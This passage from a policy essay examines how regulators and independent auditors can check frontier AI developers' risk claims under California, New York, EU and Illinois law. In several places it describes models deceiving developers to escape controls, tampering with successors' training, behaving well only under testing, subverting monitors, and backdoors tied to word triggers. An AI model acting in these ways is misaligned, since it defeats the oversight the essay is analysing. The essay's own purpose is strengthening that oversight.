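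Claude also reviewed evidence about itself, which is awkward. Anthropic recognises the general problem in its policy, which recommends that once AI can automate research, risk analyses should meet "very high evidentiary standards" and consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. The August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but no court would treat it as an independent opinion.

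As for *adversarial challenge*, outsiders examined parts of the case. METR (2026) tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 in September, without payment, through an ordinary programming interface and with some information from Anthropic. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The limits of this arrangement are disclosed, but a court would give more weight to an expert whose report the client could not edit.

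Both this test and METR's review of the August report were about automated research, but the "low" rating depends mainly on the misalignment argument, which is in a different section. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose when they depended on redacted material. Readers can therefore learn that a qualified outsider was persuaded, but they often can't see the evidence that persuaded it.

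Mowshowitz, who had to work from public documents, tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment while rejecting the company's finding on automated research. A regulator with the same documents could reasonably reach the same position, treating the rating as an honest and informed opinion without treating low risk as an established fact.

### What California and New York add

Anthropic's first voluntary promises allowed it to keep all of these documents private, and it was free to change the promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits that freedom. The law applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must publish a framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new text and its reasons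 within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

The company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or security. It must describe the kind of material it removed, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Keeping it matters because investigators can then ask for it after an accident.

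A company may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

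It is harder to say whether calling a risk "low" could ever violate this rule, because "low" is an opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same question in an investors' lawsuit, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), in which a company had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they reached it. The Court gave the example of a company that says "We believe our conduct is lawful" without having consulted a lawyer. No court appears to have applied *Omnicare* to SB 53. Doing so would sensibly distinguish mistakes from concealment. A developer could be wrong about a risk and face no penalty, while one that called a risk low and concealed the test that worried its own staff could be liable.

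Anthropic handles legal requirements in its Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, a separate document, as voluntary. Breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy might therefore not violate the rule on compliance, although a false statement about risk would presumably break the law wherever it appeared. An outsider who wants to know which commitments the state can enforce has to check which document contains them.

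SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft or alteration of model weights, or loss of control of a model, counts only if someone is killed or injured. The definition otherwise covers only harm from a catastrophic risk that actually occurs and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls. The break-ins during Anthropic's cyber evaluations injured nobody, so they appear to fall outside the definition unless the models also deceived Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins anyway and raised its risk rating because of them, but a less forthcoming developer could have stayed silent. Ziosi and colleagues recognise the general problem and recommend that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

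New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee large developers. Illinois has a similar law that also requires outside audits, which the next section covers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must supply | A public framework, and a summary of risk assessments with each new model | A public framework and similar disclosures | Technical documents; companies that sign the Code of Practice also supply a framework and a report on each model |
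| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for companies that sign the code, depending on the harm |
| Power to test the model | None in the act | None comparable to the EU's | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, the smallest that California's law covers in full. The fine would matter little to larger developers, so the publicity of a lawsuit may deter them more.

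### The European power to ask, test and order

California relies mostly on what the company chooses to write. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to go further and demand, through its AI Office, the documents that the EU AI Act requires a developer to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91). The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a company that replies with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

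A request from the AI Office makes a company's silence easier to interpret, because the company can no longer say that nobody asked, an innocent explanation that Justice Gorsuch allowed for in *Biestek*. In the Mythos 5.2 case, the AI Office might request the number of sandbox scenarios, the full transcripts, and any analysis of whether the model behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. The reply would also show if the company had never done that analysis.

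Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It can evaluate a model to check compliance only after finding the company's documents insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists. Reviewing documents first is sensible because it takes less effort than testing, but it could delay an evaluation by months if a company sends its documents slowly and in pieces.

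Under Article 93 the Commission can require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. This standard of proof is lower than a finding that the model is dangerous, and roughly matches what the earlier arithmetic would require for a temporary measure. The article sets no higher standard for a recall, even though recalling a model that turns out to be safe does far more harm than a milder measure would. A higher standard would have to come from the general EU principle that measures must be proportionate.

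Companies can meet many of their duties through the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that experts drafted with industry, civil society and others. A developer that signs its safety chapter gives the AI Office a framework and a report on each covered model, and justifies the levels of risk it accepts. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, describes signing as creating a presumption of compliance. Under the act itself, however, companies may rely on the code to show that they comply, but only official European standards create a formal presumption. The difference is important after Horizon, since the AI Office should not have to disprove a company's compliance merely because the company has signed.

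### Developers' expertise and developers' definitions

Supporters of the "trust but verify" approach, in which officials check what companies design, have a strong practical argument that few officials in 2023 could have written a useful test for automated AI research. Even Anthropic, which employs the people doing the research, has had to rewrite its own definition repeatedly, and a statute containing the first version would now require companies to measure the wrong thing. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare companies, and each incident report gives legislators new facts. Ziosi and colleagues see the law as a first step that will produce the evidence for later steps, and say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

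The Mythos 5.2 case supports their position in one respect, because preparing records for an outsider uncovered an incident that the company's own search had missed. But METR was there because Anthropic invited it. Under SB 53, a developer can truthfully report that outside evaluators played no part in its assessment and then release the model. So far, California's law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report.

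Martino Lena makes a deeper criticism, which better access would not answer. European officials can now read a company's documents and run its model, but they still judge the model largely by definitions the company wrote. She argues that many of these definitions contain value choices that look like technical details. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI counted the model's refusals as successes in tests for dangerous abilities, because it preferred to overestimate the model's abilities rather than miss any.

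That choice can decide the result. The model discussed earlier passed six of 50 laboratory-planning tasks, and its developer's framework required stronger safeguards at 20%. Suppose the model refused another ten and tried and failed the remaining 34.

| How the company counts refusals | Score | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 6 of 50, or 12% | No |
| It leaves them out | 6 of 40, or 15% | No |
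| As successes | 16 of 50, or 32% | Yes |

All three methods use the same transcripts, and an auditor could confirm every figure. A company that counted refusals as failures would look safer than OpenAI only because it was less careful.

The problem in her second example is harder to fix. OpenAI disclosed that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its belief that the model was well aligned. It also said it would not accept any further decline. For now, OpenAI decides how much decline the public should tolerate, which researchers cannot determine by experiment even though they can measure the decline itself.

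Martino Lena opposes fixed regulatory safety standards because she thinks they would be too optimistic while the technology changes so quickly. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Each company would have to explain what it chose at each point and why, so that officials could identify consistent outliers and challenge their reasons. This would require few resources and would have immediately exposed the difference in the table.

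If the law required only disclosure, companies could still choose the convenient method as long as they explained it. For some choices, a regulator could require more than an explanation. It could require every developer to report scores with refusals counted both ways, which would take little extra work because the transcripts already exist. When a company changes a threshold shortly before applying it, the regulator could also require results under both the old and new thresholds. Neither requirement would involve deciding how much risk to accept, which a legislature should do.

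In its own policy, Anthropic similarly writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to harmonise their "standards of evidence", so that developers do not gain by moving to the country that requires the least proof.

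## Audit access: who may look inside, and for whom

METR saw the private version of Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic invited it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in an essay the weakness of relying on company reports. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei offered embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer, access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day.

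The value of such an offer depends first on what the evaluators may see, then on who can dismiss them and who reads their findings.

### What each kind of access can check

| What the auditor can use | A claim this helps to check | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | "The public service refuses to give weapon instructions" | Abilities behind the filters |
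| Versions without safeguards | "Even if the filters fail, the model can't help a novice" | Abilities that the model conceals or the auditor fails to draw out |
| Internal workings and weights | "The model isn't behaving well only because it recognises a test" | Signs that nobody yet knows how to read |
| Training and testing records | "Our training never rewarded deception" | Whatever the company did not log |
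| Staff and internal discussions | "We followed our procedure, and nobody raised a serious doubt" | Doubts that staff keep to themselves |

An auditor does not always need the deepest access. To find out whether a company reported all its tests, for example, she needs the testing records, and the weights would not help her.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than question a model, though at the time outside auditors rarely had the access to do so. One concern is behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when a message contains a particular sequence of four words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences, so an auditor who tries a million messages will almost certainly miss the right one. With the weights, she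 can calculate which changes to a message push the model towards misbehaviour and use that to guide her search. She can also give a copy of the model a little extra training to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Neither method is sure to succeed, but both are much better than guessing.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for earlier access, objecting that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could already have tampered with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked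 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it. Each claim requires different evidence.

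1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert. An auditor would need the training data and the rules that rewarded the model's answers.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion. She would need several versions of the model and enough computing power to run her own tests.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use. She would need logs of what the model did for the company's staff.
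4. Monitors would notice subversive reasoning. She would need the model's raw written reasoning, which companies usually hide from customers, and the monitors themselves.

Documents alone may not be enough for an auditor. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said. An engineer can tell the auditor which documents matter, or that the important conversation was never written down.

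Privileged access can also distort what an auditor sees. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An embedded evaluator using a company account may therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does, and should repeat some tests from an ordinary customer's account.

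### AVERI's four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines access, time and independence into four levels. Its lead author runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. The paper's cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Faults it should catch | Faults it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
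| 2. Moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; selective reporting of favourable tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

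In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought the third was very difficult at best and the fourth not yet feasible. At the first level, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

The levels are useful because they help readers judge how much weight to give each report. The sentence "We found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks" sounds equally reassuring whether the auditors spent three weeks asking questions or three years inside the company. If the report is marked "level 1", readers know that nobody looked for concealment.

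The paper also describes the "abstraction error", a mistake careful auditors can make by treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An auditor might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled while its engineers use a more capable model with broader permissions and weaker filters. Or the company might connect the product to a new tool a few days after she tests it. Her report would still be accurate, but readers would learn little from it about the risk. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops being true.

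One proposal would have auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and it cites two standards for financial auditors as precedent. Those standards are milder. Under them, an accountant who cannot get enough evidence qualifies her opinion or declines to give one, and she says the accounts are wrong only if she has evidence that they are. The milder rule is a good starting point for AI audits, as it is for missing test logs.

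Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But the cost is modest for companies of this size.

### What the companies promised and what they granted

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of evaluation groups. Its letter asks companies to meet five conditions:

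- Evaluators are independent. The company does not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Several organisations with different expertise take part, and may say where they disagree.
- They can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings. The company may redact only to protect listed interests, such as security and customers' data, and only within a time limit.
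- The company does not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and funding continues after them.
- Evaluators have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic's terms come closest to the last condition. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. Anthropic also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture had announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to large businesses, so a regulator applying the Forum's first condition would want to know how Accenture separates its evaluation work from that partnership. Anthropic keeps the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged and security-sensitive information,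 though Amodei says it is not allowed to remove a finding because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI's first agreements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". For six weeks, Transluce's staff may use a few models, read their raw reasoning, and review selected tests and safety-case documents. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

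Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project that places six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine the four claims about subversion. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learned from rewards for its answers. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected most to the limits on talking with employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Evaluators cannot read staff's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators may ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. EconoTimes' *Apollo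 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported in December that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Under the conditions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a case for this rule, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and an attestation commits the company to an answer. But American evidence law takes nearly the opposite approach. Under Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the hearsay rule does not stop an opponent from using an employee's statement against her employer if she made it about her own work while she held the job. The employer can contradict the statement but cannot keep it out by refusing to confirm it. Apollo may at least report that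 OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers will know there is a gap.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible partners when nobody forced it to, but that the terms break Altman's promise. He doubts that the fourth partner, Goodfire, is acting as an evaluator. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and he compares this to contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but a regulator should still count its findings as developer-supplied evidence because the developer is the client.

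### Who hires, pays and dismisses the auditor

On 3 December the White House published dates for an accord that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety-monitoring team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the auditor pledge just by signing a contract by 31 December.

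Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that the act sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. California has created a register of AI auditors and banned unregistered ones, and Virginia is studying a licence.

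In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this is the first federal audit mandate OpenAI has supported. Public accounts of the bill don't make clear who would choose, pay or dismiss the auditors, or who would receive their reports. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The same article notes that the revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Without them, an auditor may have little to measure a company against except the company's own framework.

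| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers | Unclear | The public, after redactions |
| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | Transluce funds its staff; OpenAI covers computing | The pilot lasts six weeks, and OpenAI decides on extra access | A board committee in full, the public in part |
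| AVERI's level 3 | Unclear, but only accredited auditors qualify | Someone other than the developer | Unclear | An oversight body in full, the public in summary |
| White House accord | The company | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the company | Apparently the company | Unclear | The public, under the act's publication rules |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government | Presumably the government | Presumably the government | Presumably the government |

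The best evidence that these terms matter comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Industrial plants there had long hired and paid the firms that audited their pollution. Under that system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some measurements. Those auditors became 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. Judging an AI model is also far more complex than measuring smoke, so a biased AI auditor has more room to be lenient without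 lying.

Anthropic has proposed something similar for federal law. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would stop "evaluator shopping", or picking the most lenient firm. Until such a system exists, a simpler protection is available for dismissals. When an American public company changes its accountant, it must disclose any recent disagreements with the former accountant, who then writes a letter stating whether the disclosure is accurate. An AI developer could owe the regulator the same disclosure whenever it dismisses an evaluator or lets the evaluator's contract lapse.

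*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in July, using as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokers fund and which can fine or expel them. That authority has power because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency oversees it. An AI body without those two features would depend on its members' consent. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless somebody can require the companies to fix the problems those testers find.

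### Auditors and opponents

Courts rely on opponents, such as Corey Pickett's lawyers, who gain only by finding faults. Almost every proposal for AI in 2026 relies instead on auditors, who certify that a company's claims are accurate and can do their job well without finding anything wrong.

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why an organisation might pay people to argue one side. Its economic model can be adapted to a regulator that blocks an AI model if it receives only strong evidence of danger, relaxes the safeguards if it receives only strong evidence of safety, and otherwise changes nothing. Suppose that searching for either kind of evidence costs $1 million and succeeds 30% of the time. The regulator cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so it pays them according to the decision that follows.

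1. A single auditor earns a reward whenever the decision changes. If she makes only one search, she has a 30% chance of the reward. If she makes both, her chance is 42%, because finding evidence on both sides would leave the decision unchanged.
2. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the reward must be about $8.3 million to make it worth $1 million. She collects it 42% of the time, and the regulator pays $3.5 million on average.
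3. Now suppose that two people search, one for danger and one for safety, and each earns a reward if the decision goes her way. Each wins 21% of the time, when she succeeds and the other fails. A reward of about $4.8 million is enough, and the regulator pays $2 million on average.

If each search succeeded half the time or more, no reward of this kind would persuade one auditor to make both, because the second search would be at least as likely to lose her the reward as to earn it. This result depends heavily on assuming that nobody can check the auditor's effort. But an AI auditor leaves transcripts and test logs, and a regulator could repeat a sample of her tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so a fixed fee with checks might work well.

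The model also suggests that public money would do the most good by funding the search for evidence of danger. Developers already search for evidence of safety at their own expense, but no well-funded party gains from finding danger. A regulator could, for instance, pay an outside team for each serious fault that a neutral panel confirms.

The most obvious drawback of opposition is delay, because a paid opponent can always ask for another month. A fixed period that runs alongside the audit would limit the delay. Expense is harder to avoid, because the opponent repeats some of the auditor's work, the developer must answer each objection, and the panel needs its own experts.

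Partisanship also affects the evidence. An opponent who tries 1,000 prompts and submits only the worst answer is selecting her results, as is a developer who reports the lowest score from five runs, so she too should log every attempt. If her reward rises with the severity of the fault she finds, she has a reason to exaggerate, and employees may speak less frankly to someone who is paid to embarrass their company. It would be sensible to give the auditor access to staff, and to give the opponent the models and records but send her questions for staff through the panel.

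Elon Musk has proposed that rival companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find flaws, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets. Two companies that expect to test each other every year might instead quietly agree to test leniently.

### Secrets, shortages and loyalties

Companies reasonably fear that outsiders will leak what they see. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest protections that other industries use, such as monitored devices, work on company premises, and "clean teams" who may see a rival's secrets during merger talks but take no part in business decisions. These methods make theft harder, but they may also let the company watch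 the evaluator's tests and prepare for them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want testing environments that also hide the tests from the company. Researchers have tried such a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models not in commercial use.

Some findings are dangerous in themselves, such as a working method of bypassing a filter. Evaluators can give these to the company and the regulator and leave them out of the public report. The harder question is who decides what else to remove. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". An evaluator who has read both versions can at least judge the cuts. METR (2026) assessed the redactions in Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 against four criteria. The method has limits. In an earlier review,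 METR (2025) asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its assessment depended on, but could not publish the answers. A regulator with power to demand the full text, as the EU's AI Office has, would not need to rely on the evaluator's word.

Qualified auditors are scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because nobody else can audit that role's work. Apollo Research's six people cannot do that at a company of OpenAI's size. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more practical approach, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims instead of examining everything. This saves effort but lets the developer decide what gets examined, so evaluators should also be free to investigate dangers that those claims omit. Funding is becoming less of an obstacle, at least for METR,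 the best-known group, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

The last objection concerns the evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the movement of staff between AI companies and the Forum's members, and reports that many of those members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats disaster from AI as a leading concern. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar doubts among White House officials. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. Others in the field answer that AI research has always been a small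 community, and that people who have built frontier models are well placed to test them.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the Forum's conflict-of-interest standard, AEF-1, overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary while he is testing its model. The example is extreme, but the standard should cover job offers made during an evaluation. The hope of being invited back is a more common pressure, and disclosure alone does little to relieve it. Evaluators would feel it much less if their next contract came from a regulator or a central fund.

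Courts rarely exclude a witness for such ties. The other side exposes them, and the judge or jury decides how much they matter. That approach works here if readers consider how each tie might bias the evaluator. Someone who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to reassure, while someone who has long believed that AI could destroy humanity may be too quick to see danger. As with a company's own admissions, a finding that goes against the evaluator's apparent interest or beliefs deserves more weight. METR's agreement that Anthropic's July models posed low catastrophic risk is more persuasive to someone who thinks METR is alarmist than to someone who thinks it wants to keep its access.

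Disclosure will not reveal the friendships that form when auditors share an office with the staff they audit. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Edwards calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at reactors, has long limited how many years each may stay at one site. AI companies could rotate evaluators in the same way, but because so few people are qualified, each move would lose some of the knowledge that made the access worth having.
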